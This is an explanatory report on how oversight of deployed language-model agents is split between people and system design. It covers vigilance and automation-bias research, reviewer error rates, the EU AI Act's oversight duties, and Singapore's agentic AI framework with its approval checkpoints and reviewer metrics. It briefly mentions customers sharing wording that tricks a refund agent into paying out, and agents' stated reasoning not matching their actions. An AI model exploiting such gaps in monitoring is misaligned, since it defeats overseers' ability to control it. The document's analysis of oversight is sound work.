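# How oversight work is divided between people and system design when large language models are deployed

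## What oversight work consists of and who can do it

A large language model is a computer program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. Organisations use such models to answer customers, write software, prepare legal documents and help clinicians. The models make mistakes, some of which look just like good work, so deploying them creates oversight work. This work consists of monitoring the system, verifying its output and coordinating who deals with what, in order to keep the system's behaviour acceptable. People do some of it, and the rest can be built into the system's design, for instance as a spending limit or a second model that checks the first.

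OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, a manual for developers, includes a refund agent among its examples. An agent is a language model that takes several steps towards a goal and acts through tools such as a browser, a command line or a database. If an online shop used one to handle refunds, a customer might write that a kettle arrived broken. The agent would read the message, look up the order, check the complaint against the shop's policy, and either refund the money or decline.

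Monitoring means watching the system while it runs to notice when something goes wrong. In the shop, somebody has to notice that refunds have doubled overnight, or that customers are sharing wording that gets the agent to pay out. Verification means checking whether a particular output, plan or action is correct and acceptable. For the kettle refund, the shop checks that the customer bought it within the return period and that $40 is the right sum. Coordination means deciding who or what does which task, passing on the information needed and arranging handovers. The shop must choose the sum above which a person takes over, make sure that person gets the order history along with the complaint, and have somebody on shift to receive the case. Doing one of these jobs well does not get the others done. For example, a clerk who checks refunds one at a time can approve forty plausible claims without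 noticing that they all came from the same address.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) is a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. Under this definition, oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. Because oversight must be deliberate, an organisation has to name the overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. Oversight work is a broader notion than human oversight, because software can do some of it with nobody present, for example by capping payments.

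The same paper separates human oversight into three layers. At the shop, a clerk who reverses a single refund works in the real-time layer. A developer who notices the error rate rising over several weeks and changes the system works in the systemic layer, and an officer who checks the refunds against consumer law works in the compliance layer.

### The possible holders of a task

The provider builds or sells the AI system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. The provider can shape the model's behaviour and decide which controls come with the product, but it rarely sees individual decisions, such as a refund. The deployer knows its own policy and customers, and it decides how many staff to assign to oversight. It can appoint an overseer, a person whose duties include watching or checking the system. If it appoints nobody, the ordinary users who work with the output tend to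 end up doing the checking.

Fixed rules and automated reviewers can also do oversight work. A fixed rule, such as a block on any refund above $200, is not affected by fatigue, but it covers only the cases its author foresaw. An automated reviewer is a model that decides, in place of a person, whether an agent's action may run. It can use context that a rule ignores, but it makes mistakes of its own.

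Most real designs mix these holders. The sample code in OpenAI's developer documentation page *Guardrails and human review* includes a tool that cancels a customer's order. The model can decide that a cancellation is needed, but the run pauses until a person approves or rejects it. A request to approve or reject a single action is called a permission prompt. A checkpoint is more general. It is a defined point in a workflow where the system must stop until a person decides. *OpenAI Agent Design Patterns*, an online summary of the company's advice, rates each tool as low, medium or high risk according to whether its effects are reversible, what access it has and how much money is involved. It gives the example of pausing before a large refund. Escalation means passing a decision from an automated process to a person. Maginative's *How to Build AI Agents*, a press report on OpenAI's guide, lists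 repeated failure by the agent as another reason to escalate.

A person assigned to oversight may not have the power to carry it out. In *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) distinguish between an activity, the actor who performs it and the authority to turn its result into a consequential decision. They write about research teams, but the distinction applies equally well to a refund desk. They argue that human approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks and actually override the recommendation. Without those powers, approval may become a formality, and the person may be blamed for outcomes they can't control. A refund clerk who sees only a sum of money and two buttons, with no order history, is in that position.

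Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, add the people affected by the results. They distinguish these people from the person or institution that delegates a task and from the operator who approves actions or takes over. A customer whom the agent wrongly refuses may have no part in either role, so Zhu and Cai want separate channels through which such people can learn of a decision, contest it and obtain a remedy.

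### Four times at which the work can happen

The timing of a check limits what it can achieve. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents. They found four forms of oversight work: control in advance, joint planning, monitoring during the run and review afterwards. Earlier research had mostly described people who respond during a run or evaluate its results. The division partly reflects the interview questions, which covered the time before, during and after a run, and the researchers call it an organising device. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The four forms are still useful for sorting oversight tasks well beyond programming.

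Before the agent runs, the shop writes its instructions, caps the sums it can pay and perhaps tests it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its actions cannot affect anything outside. These steps require no extra work for each refund, but they work only if somebody has anticipated the failure.

Joint planning rarely comes up when the agent handles a complaint about a single kettle. It matters when the shop asks the agent to clear a backlog of 3,000 complaints, because it lets a person correct the approach before the agent transfers any money. The developers in the study often broke large jobs into small pieces at this stage, which made the results easier to test.

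During the run, a person or a program can pause the agent or refuse an action. The developers seldom did either. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning unprompted, and some found that correcting an agent halfway was unreliable. One preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the developers rarely watched because their tasks were small, and a short run leaves little to watch. If so, not watching was reasonable for these developers but would be a poor habit to copy on long runs.

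After the agent finishes, the reviewer has the result and often a trace, which is the agent's record of its plans, steps and sources. Review is easiest to schedule at this point, and the developers talked about it more than any other form. It can still be early enough for a coding agent's work if nobody is using the code yet, but once an agent has paid out a mistaken refund, the reviewer can only recover the money or fix the cause.

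### Which functions to automate

Psychologists and engineers studied this division of labour in aircraft and power plants long before language models existed. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. The four functions are gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting, and each can be automated to a different degree. The paperTitle argues that automation changes human activity and does not merely supplant it. For refunds, one shop might fully automate the first two functions, let the model suggest a decision, and leave the payment to a clerk. Another might automate all four and keep a clerk for complaints. Both would say they use AI for refunds, but the first clerk checks every case, while the second sees only cases that have already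 gone wrong.

The scheme describes a division of work better than it predicts how the people in it will perform. In a reply to another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often fail to match real operations.

### Why the leftover work is hard

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of what automation leaves to people. It is mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She argues that designers may see human operators as unreliable and so automate as much as possible. Operators are left with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, whether or not people do them well, and designers may have given little thought to supporting those tasks.

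The operator usually still has to monitor the automatic system and take over, or call someone who can, when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice, and knowledge of what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone called in by an alarm has had no time to do this and must act on minimal information while the plant is behaving unusually. The operator therefore needs to be more skilled than average, despite having practiced less than average.

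Bainbridge argued that monitoring is harder than it looks, for two reasons. People cannot keep up effective attention to a display on which almost nothing happens, so they need an alarm to alert them, and then someone must notice when the alarm fails. Her more fundamental objection was that the monitor "has been given an impossible task", because the company installed the automatic system to do the job better than the operator. If a computer weighs more factors, faster and more exactly, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable, and it is unclear what to base that judgement on if human judgement was inadequate for the task to begin with.

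Bainbridge's argument carries over only partly to a refund agent. Its last step assumes a machine that outperforms the person and follows fully specified rules. A language model does not apply a refund policy that way, and a clerk with the order on screen can often judge a single refund well but struggles with the volume. Bainbridge's points about attention and about taking over without context apply fully to someone who must find a few bad refunds among thousands or take over a conversation the agent has already mishandled.

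### Vigilance and automation bias

The research on attention goes back to the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers missed more German submarines the longer they were on watch, even though they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and he built a laboratory task that imitated a radar display. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent after 30 minutes and then declined more gradually over the rest of a two-hour session. This decline is milder than Bainbridge's claim of impossibility suggests. Later experiments found that people also detect fewer signals when signals are rare, which is a problem for anyone monitoring a system that is usually right.

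*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of vigilance research, reports Mackworth's finding that a break, a salient interruption such as a telephone call, or feedback on results could restore performance, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Researchers still dispute why performance declines. Observers may become less able to tell a signal from background, become more reluctant to report one, or stop paying attention for stretches of the watch. People who answer permission prompts face a related problem called approval fatigue, in which attention declines after many similar requests.

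Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Skitka's *Automation*, a report on experiments for NASA, describes a test with 80 students on a simplified flight simulator. The students tracked a target, watched gauges and reported their position at set points on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six out of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid gave wrong advice that the instruments contradicted. Students followed this advice 3.92 times out of six on average, even though they knew the instruments were always accurate.

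The students with the aid thought it was about 82 percent reliable, when the true figure was 94 percent, so blind faith does not explain why they followed it. The aid raised overall performance from 83.68 to 88.67 correct responses out of 100, but it concentrated the remaining errors in the cases where it had failed, which are the cases that a human check exists to catch. The participants were students with ten minutes of practice, and the effect may be larger or smaller among professionals.

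### Two ways for a reviewer to be wrong

A reviewer, whether a person, a rule or a model, can let a bad action through or stop a good one. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions or wrong outputs that the reviewer lets through. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions or correct outputs that the reviewer stops. If an agent proposes 1,000 refunds, of which 20 are wrong, and a clerk checks them all, the miss rate is the share of the 20 wrong refunds that the clerk approves, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the 980 correct refunds that the clerk stops.

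| | Clerk stops it | Clerk lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Correct refunds | 49 | 931 | 980 |

The clerk approves 5 of the 20 wrong refunds, a miss rate of 25 percent, and stops 49 of the 980 correct ones, a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Of the 64 refunds the clerk stops, only 15 are wrong, so more than three in four stops delay a customer unnecessarily. A single accuracy figure would not show these two kinds of error separately. A clerk who approved everything without reading would be right 98 percent of the time but would miss every wrong refund.

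If a better agent makes only 4 errors in 1,000 and the clerk's two rates stay the same, the clerk catches 3 errors, misses 1 and stops about 50 correct refunds. Only about one in eighteen of the stopped refunds is an error. Customers complain about the delays, and the clerk has good reason to become more lenient. Leniency lowers the false-alarm rate but raises the miss rate. To lower both, the clerk needs to tell good refunds from bad ones more reliably, for example with a screen that also shows the order history or a photograph of the kettle.

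### Judging a division of the work

Four questions apply to any division of oversight work between people and system design. The first is who holds each task, in practice as well as on paper. Another is whether the holder can do it. According to Gaube and colleagues, the overseer must have the right information, notice what matters in it, interpret it correctly, and be able to act on it with an intervention that works in that situation. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

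The third question is how much staff time the work takes, how long it delays customers, and how much attention each unnecessary stop uses up. The last question is who is responsible for failures. Gaube and colleagues consider the most critical danger of poor design to be that it can give people responsibility without the means to prevent harm, which creates an illusion of human control. If the shop's clerk has four seconds per refund and a target for the number approved, the clerk's name on an approval is weak evidence that the clerk made the decision.

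## The EU AI Act: duties of providers, deployers and appointed overseers

The European Union's AI Act divides oversight work between the provider of an AI system and its deployer. The law entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its oversight duties cover two groups of high-risk systems. Annex I covers AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, that need an outside assessment before sale. Annex III lists sensitive uses in areas such as recruitment, education, essential services and law enforcement. The oversight duties do not apply to either group yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

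### What the provider must build

The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in particular those that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. On this wording, a provider cannot use oversight as a substitute for meeting those requirements.

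The provider must work out what oversight the system needs, in proportion to its risks, autonomy and context of use. It can meet the duty by building a measure into the system before sale, such as a screen that withholds a result until a person has opened the underlying document. It can also identify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as a second reading of every tenth case. The provider may combine the two approaches.

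The provider must also deliver the system in a form that enables the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

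Some of these are much easier to provide than others. An engineer can install and test a stop button, but it is harder to turn awareness of automation bias into better decisions. The students in Skitka's study often followed wrong advice even though they had accurate instruments to check it against.

Article 14 sets a minimum number of people for only one kind of high-risk system, remote biometric identification, which can match a face in a crowd to a watchlist, for instance. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

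### What the deployer must organise

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to use the system according to the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Authority matters because a junior employee may know that a result is wrong but not dare to reverse it. The article does not define support, which could include time, tools and a colleague to ask.

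The deployer must also monitor the system's operation. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. It must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

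Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system's performance after the sale, under a written plan that forms part of the technical documentation. Deployers see individual failures first, so the plan depends partly on what they report.

| Task | Provider | Deployer | Appointed overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making oversight possible | Builds in measures, or identifies them for the deployer | Carries out the measures left to it | Uses them |
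| Preparing the overseer | Supplies instructions and explains the system's limits | Chooses, trains, empowers and supports the person | Learns how the system works and fails |
| Monitoring | Follows performance after sale | Watches operation and reports risks and incidents | Notices anomalies |
| Verification | Makes the output interpretable | Organises who checks what | Interprets the output; may disregard or reverse it |
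| Stopping | Builds a way to halt safely | Suspends use if a risk appears | Intervenes or stops the system |
| Records | Designs the system to log events | Keeps the logs for at least six months | No separate duty |

The last column describes abilities and expected work. Articles 14 and 26 place legal duties on the provider and the deployer, not on the overseer personally.

### A model that ranks job applicants

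Suppose a retailer receives 2,000 applications for 20 jobs. It buys a system that uses a language model to compare each CV with the job description and give the applicant a score. A recruiter then decides which of the 100 applicants with the highest scores to interview.

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, examine a system of this kind. Working with a bank's software and compliance teams, they turned Articles 9 to 15 and the Act's annex on technical documentation into 94 checklist items and 488 questions for providers. They leave testing the questions in real recruitment settings to later research, so the toolkit is best read as a detailed description of the duties.

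The system is fairly clearly high-risk, because Annex III names systems that filter applications and evaluate candidates. The recruiter's final say does not change this. According to the Commission's draft guidelines, quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". *AI Act*, a law firm's overview (Kowalski, 2026), lists exceptions, including narrow procedural tasks and preparatory work, provided that the system poses no significant risk of harm. A system whose score determines which 100 of 2,000 applicants a recruiter reads about would probably not qualify.

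The division of duties is also clear, as long as the retailer buys a finished product. The vendor is the provider, even if it built the product on another company's language model, and must give the recruiter the means to understand and overrule a score. The retailer must appoint and train the recruiter, keep the logs and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system. If the retailer instead creates its own agent to sift CVs, it becomes a provider, according to Data Protection Report. It would then hold the duties in both the provider and deployer columns of the table.

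The recruiter could step in at more than one point. Punzi and colleagues ask providers whether oversight takes place after each critical step or only at the end. In the retailer's arrangement it comes at the end, and the recruiter sees only high scorers. If the software misreads the layout of a good candidate's CV and scores it low, the candidate ends up among the 1,900 whom nobody looks at, so the recruiter has no occasion to use their full power to reverse the result.

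The toolkit also includes a question about scores whose differences are not statistically meaningful. The applicants ranked 100th and 101st may be equally suitable, yet only one reaches the recruiter. The Act requires the vendor to make the output interpretable, but it does not prescribe a warning about near-ties or a rule for where to set the cutoff.

The vendor may have trouble explaining the scores. Under the Act, the company behind the underlying model has to give the vendor only part of the documentation that it must make available to regulators, and it can protect trade secrets. Punzi and colleagues warn that this leaves gaps in the evidence the vendor needs. They also caution in their toolkit that explanations written by the language model may be unreliable. A recruiter who reads a fluent explanation of why an applicant scored 62 may therefore learn little about what produced the score.

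Caseload is the largest open question. Reading all 2,000 CVs would take one person about 167 hours, or a month of work, at five minutes each, and about 17 hours at 30 seconds each. Article 26 sets no maximum caseload, and it expressly leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. The toolkit's questions on Article 14 cover the overseer's training, the frequency of monitoring and whether more than one person checks each case, but not how many cases one overseer handles.

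Neither article gives the retailer a maximum caseload, but a caseload can still be unlawful. An authority could argue that a recruiter with 30 seconds per CV lacks the necessary support, or that nobody can effectively oversee the system at that speed.

As a compromise, the recruiter could read a random 100 of the 1,900 rejected CVs, which would take a little over eight hours at five minutes each. If the model had wrongly rejected 2 percent of the 1,900, or 38 people, the sample would include about two of them on average. That might be enough to reveal a problem with the system, although the retailer would still have to find the other 36. Articles 14 and 26 do not specifically require such a sample or rule it out.

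### Language-model uses outside these duties

Many common uses of language models fall outside both annexes, including the refund agent for broken kettles, ordinary coding agents, meeting summaries and marketing copy. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the draft guidelines, coverage depends on the purpose the provider intends for the system, so the same language model can be subject to the duties in one product but not in another. Splitting a product into parts does not avoid the duties. If one agent summarises CVs and another ranks the summaries, the guidelines treat them as a single system.

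A few lighter duties also apply outside the high-risk categories. Since 2 August 2026, providers of chatbots have had to make sure that users know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Providers and deployers of any AI system must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though the 2026 amendment makes clear that they need not guarantee any particular level. Neither duty requires anyone to check an agent's actions. Organisations outside the high-risk categories can turn to voluntary guidance on such checks, such as Singapore's framework for AI agents.

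The Act exempts private individuals from the deployer's obligations when they use AI only for personal, non-professional purposes (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the amended Act). For example, someone who asks a chatbot to rank flats to rent does not have to appoint an overseer.

### Dates, guidelines and standards

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 and set the August 2028 date for Annex I. The legislators' main reasons were delays in producing technical standards and guidance and in setting up the national authorities that will enforce the rules.

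Older systems get further relief. If a vendor puts its applicant-ranking product on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only once the vendor significantly changes the product's design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amending regulation does not settle whether replacing a product's underlying language model counts as a significant change. If it does, the exemption may be short-lived for products built on these models, since vendors replace them often.

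The Commission's guidance so far covers which systems are high-risk. It published the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* on 19 May 2026, and Kowalski expected the final version by the end of the year. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that guidance on how to comply will follow separately. The amended Act calls for guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, among others, but gives no date for them. It sets a deadline of 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties begin, for guidance on the provider's monitoring plan.

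More detail on oversight should come from a technical standard, which the European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write, according to its *General FAQ*. Providers that follow a harmonised standard can gain a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume they meet the requirements it covers. In December 2025, the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, still referred to a single draft on logging, transparency and human oversight. Oversight now has a separate draft, the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which DIN, the German standards institute, published on 7 August 2026. Public comment in Germany closed on 7 October.

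The contents list of the DIN draft includes clauses on reaction time, the review of oversight assignments, and "Overload and conflict". A rule on caseload would most likely appear in the last clause, but the heading alone doesn't show whether that clause sets a limit or only requires providers to consider one. Because the document is a draft, following it gives no presumption of conformity.

### Can a duty to oversee make a bad system look acceptable?

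Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, doubts the whole approach of requiring human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared what 41 policies expect of people with research on how people perform. The research suggested that people cannot reliably provide the oversight expected of them. They often fail to tell good algorithmic advice from bad, so they accept errors and override correct results, and explanations do not reliably help.

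Green concludes that an oversight rule can waste effort and also make a flawed algorithm easier to adopt, because the agency can answer criticism by pointing to the official who checks the algorithm. The rule also moves blame from the agency and the vendor to that official. Green would instead require an agency to first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review that case and approve or reject it.

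Defenders of the AI Act can reply that Article 14 makes the provider responsible for making oversight workable. If the retailer's recruiter cannot interpret a score, an authority would first ask whether the vendor designed the system properly, and the vendor could not use the recruiter's failure to spot an error as a defence. A company also cannot avoid the high-risk rules by adding a human approver, which closes one of the loopholes that worried Green. The separate requirements on data and accuracy apply however good the oversight is.

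This answers Green's point about blame better than his point about ability. A legal duty to make oversight effective does not show that anyone knows how to do so, and the vendor may lack information about the model it has to make understandable. The retailer, not the vendor, also sets the recruiter's caseload, and a well-designed screen may work at 40 CVs a day and fail at 400.

The outcome will depend heavily on what inspectors accept as proof. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to experiments that measure whether oversight works in a particular setting. A checklist might require that the overseer know about the tendency to trust AI outputs too much, which the vendor could satisfy with a training slide. In an experiment, testers might plant 20 wrongly ranked applicants among the real ones and count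 how many the recruiter catches under a normal workload. The checklist would leave most of Green's objection unanswered, but the experiment would supply much of the evidence he wants. The draft standard has a clause headed "Testing for automation bias", and its final wording may determine which kind of proof providers have to produce.

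## Singapore's framework for AI agents: checkpoints, and checks on the reviewers

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, for organisations that build or buy AI agents. IMDA released the first version in January and version 1.5, which draws on feedback from more than 60 companies, in May. Unlike the EU's rules for high-risk systems, the framework covers ordinary coding agents and refund agents, but it is voluntary.

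In May 2026 Sylvia Lim, a Member of Parliament, asked what would turn the voluntary code into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. The country's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), replied that organisations should not allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review, and that it would adjust the framework as necessary. It did not say what would lead it to make the standards enforceable. *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (Tan, 2026) reported in October that the government was looking at how to strengthen its frameworks for more autonomous agents.

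The framework starts from the premise that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows is impractical at scale. If a company's agents take 5,000 actions a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, checking them all would take almost 42 hours, or more than five people's working days. Hiring those people might not solve the problem. IMDA warns that agents can do harm before anyone detects it, and that constant approval work leads to automation bias and alert fatigue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that reviewers may stop paying attention long before a serious error reaches them, so the decline can go unnoticed.

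*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer with approval fatigue. In the simulation, safety was highest when the system sent the reviewer only some of the actions. The simulation assumes fatigue, so companies can't use it to determine how many requests a real person can handle.

### Who does what inside an organisation

IMDA goes into more detail than the EU AI Act on how a deployer could divide the work among its staff. Decision makers, such as board members and department heads, set the goals, choose which uses to permit and limit the data agents can reach. Product teams design the agents, test them before release, monitor them afterwards and teach people to use them. Cybersecurity teams set minimum safeguards and regularly attack the system to find weaknesses. Users attend training, follow usage policies and report faults.

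This list is only an illustration, but it omits approving an agent's actions and auditing those approvals, two jobs on which the rest of the framework depends. A company that copied the list would still have to decide who does each.

PwC Singapore, a professional services firm, contributed a case study with a more specific division of oversight work. Three coordinated agents draft the research and analysis sections of the firm's internal reports in seconds. The use case owner confirms the firm has a legitimate need for the system and makes sure human oversight is in place. A technology risk team advises on controls and access rights. The firm's AI Factory builds the system, adds safeguards and watches for changes in the underlying model. Users and subject specialists check each draft for accuracy, completeness and consistency with the firm's methods before anyone relies on it.

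It makes sense for the AI Factory to handle model changes, because a specialist who sees one draft at a time would struggle to notice that a new model had made drafts slightly worse across the firm. Specialists still have to verify the drafts, and faster drafting doesn't shorten that work. If a section contains 40 factual claims and each takes two minutes to trace to its source, checking takes 80 minutes. PwC gives no figures for checking time or errors found. Its case study is good evidence that responsibilities are clearly divided, but it doesn't establish that the specialists have time to do the checking.

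### Limits enforced by the system

An instruction in a prompt, such as "do not open the payroll database", works only if the model follows it. IMDA prefers that the company remove the agent's access to the database. Likewise, if an agent must follow a fixed procedure, developers should build the sequence into the workflow. Fixed rules work less well for risks that are hard to define in advance, such as harmful content, and IMDA accepts that a model may be the better safeguard for these.

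System limits can also reduce the number of decisions people have to make. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent can use, which expense limits apply and the most it can transfer in total. Hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The director sets the limits once a month instead of approving each step. Because the total transfer limit includes a buffer above base salaries, a small overpayment could still get through, so somebody needs to check the results.

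### Four kinds of checkpoint

For actions that the agent can still take, IMDA suggests four grounds for requiring a person's approval:

- high stakes, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law;
- irreversibility, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments;
- atypical behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
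- limits that users set themselves, such as approval for purchases above a certain sum.

The entry on irreversible actions, taken literally, would stop the shop's refund agent at every refund, because each one is a payment. Elsewhere the framework mentions approval for payments above a set amount, which is more workable, but the shop has to choose the amount. Checkpoints for atypical behaviour are harder to build because they need software that can recognise normal behaviour. They would also miss a fraudster whose claims resemble everyone else's.

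The framework also says that a request for approval should be short and clear and state the risk, because a reviewer may not be able to decipher a long log. Approve and reject buttons are enough for a simple action such as opening a database. For a complex plan, it may be better for the reviewer to edit the plan before the agent starts, and for a high-risk action the company can require a written reason. IMDA also suggests showing a confidence score where useful. That could backfire if reviewers start to approve anything with a high score.

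### How CodeBuddy asks for approval

CodeBuddy is a coding agent that the Chinese technology company Tencent built and its own engineers use. It can plan, write, test and deploy code. Its default settings ask for more approval as the risk of an action rises:

| Action | Approval by default | How long approval lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files | Not needed | Does not apply |
| Editing files | Needed | One session |
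| Running a command on the computer | Needed | Permanently, for that project or command |
| Making a network request | Needed | No duration given |
| Using an external tool | Depends on rules that allow, ask or deny | A newly connected tool server also needs a trust check |

Users and organisations can change the defaults for each project. They may reasonably let an agent edit freely in a prototype with no access to live systems, but a project that holds passwords or customer data needs stricter settings.

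The permanent approvals save the most attention and carry the most risk, since one decision can cover hundreds of later commands. To reduce this risk, Tencent monitors commands for signs of tampering. In its example, a developer approves a command that downloads documentation. A later version of the command also writes an unexpected file to the computer, so CodeBuddy can ask for approval again. This protects the developer only if the monitor flags the change as suspicious.

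CodeBuddy also explains complex commands in plain language. For a database backup, the developer reads that the agent will make a full compressed copy, save it in a stated location, and leave the original unchanged. A developer who can't read the command can at least object to the location. But that developer depends on the explanation matching the command, and IMDA cautions that a model's stated reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. Tencent does not report how many prompts its engineers see or how many dangerous commands they refuse.

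### Override rate and response time

Version 1.5 added two indicators for checking the reviewers. The override rate is how often they reject or modify an agent's actions, and a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. Response time is how long they take to review an action, and a short time may be a sign of automation bias or fatigue.

The override rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many actions are bad. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions and 10 of them, or 1 percent, are bad:

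| Reviewer | Actions stopped | Bad actions stopped | Override rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10 | 10 | 1% | 0% |
| Careless, stops 10 at random | 10 | 0.1 on average | 1% | 99% |
| Overcautious | 50 | 5 | 5% | 50% |

The perfect reviewer and the careless one have the same override rate. The overcautious reviewer looks the most vigilant but approves half of the bad actions. The rate also depends on how often the agent takes bad actions. If a better model took only 2 bad actions in 1,000, a perfect reviewer's override rate would drop to 0.2 percent, and a manager who watched only that number might suspect that the reviewer was tired.

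Response time is ambiguous too. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent and the share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent, which could mean that they scrutinized the code less or that the code had improved. The median time between submission and review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that includes the time the code spent waiting, so it doesn't show how long reviewers spent reading. A company would learn more by timing the review from when the reviewer opens the request. Even then, only very short times are strong evidence. For example, someone who approves a two-page plan in three seconds can't have read it.

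IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm. This could identify a careless reviewer on a careful team, but if nearly everyone approves requests without reading them, it would flag the person who does read them.

A better approach is to have a second person carefully recheck a sample of approved actions. If 1 percent of the approved actions are bad, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of containing at least one. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends combining such sampling with data on approval times, edit rates and rejection rates, and testing whether reviewers catch planted errors. It points out that if approvals are a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than its settings indicate.

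IMDA's newer testing work focuses on the agents. In October 2026 it released a starter kit for testing them. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists the kit's four steps: identify risks, design tests, analyse the results and logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. A deployer that also wants to test its reviewers has to design much of that test itself.

### Sorting actions into tiers

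Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives its customers similar advice in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, which sorts actions into three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run without approval. Medium-risk actions also run, but the system notifies an operator. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person's approval. As in Singapore's framework, the system enforces the rule before the agent can act and doesn't rely on the agent's own judgement of the risk.

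AWS gives more detail about the process around each approval. An automated filter first removes actions that break company policy, leaving people with the ambiguous cases. If a reviewer doesn't respond in time, the request goes to someone else or the system falls back to a safe default. The company also monitors the length of the queue, which can reveal an overloaded team before its decisions get worse. AWS recommends that requests include the agent's reasoning and the execution history, while IMDA warns against long logs. A short summary with the history one click away would follow both recommendations.

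Dayos, a business software company, also uses three tiers for its internal IT requests, but divides them differently. Its agent handles about 60 percent of requests, such as password resets and requests for access, without an engineer. For another 30 percent, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes. The company assigned each type of request to a tier based on how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

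Dayos treats everything in its lowest tier as fully reversible. That is true of most password resets but doubtful for access requests. The company can withdraw access that the agent should not have granted, but the user may already have read a confidential file. The user who made the request also confirms the agent's proposal, and has little reason to object to getting too much access. A reviewer audits a selection of these cases biweekly, so a mistake may last until the next audit, which can catch it only if the selection includes it.

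### Loosening approval as an agent proves reliable

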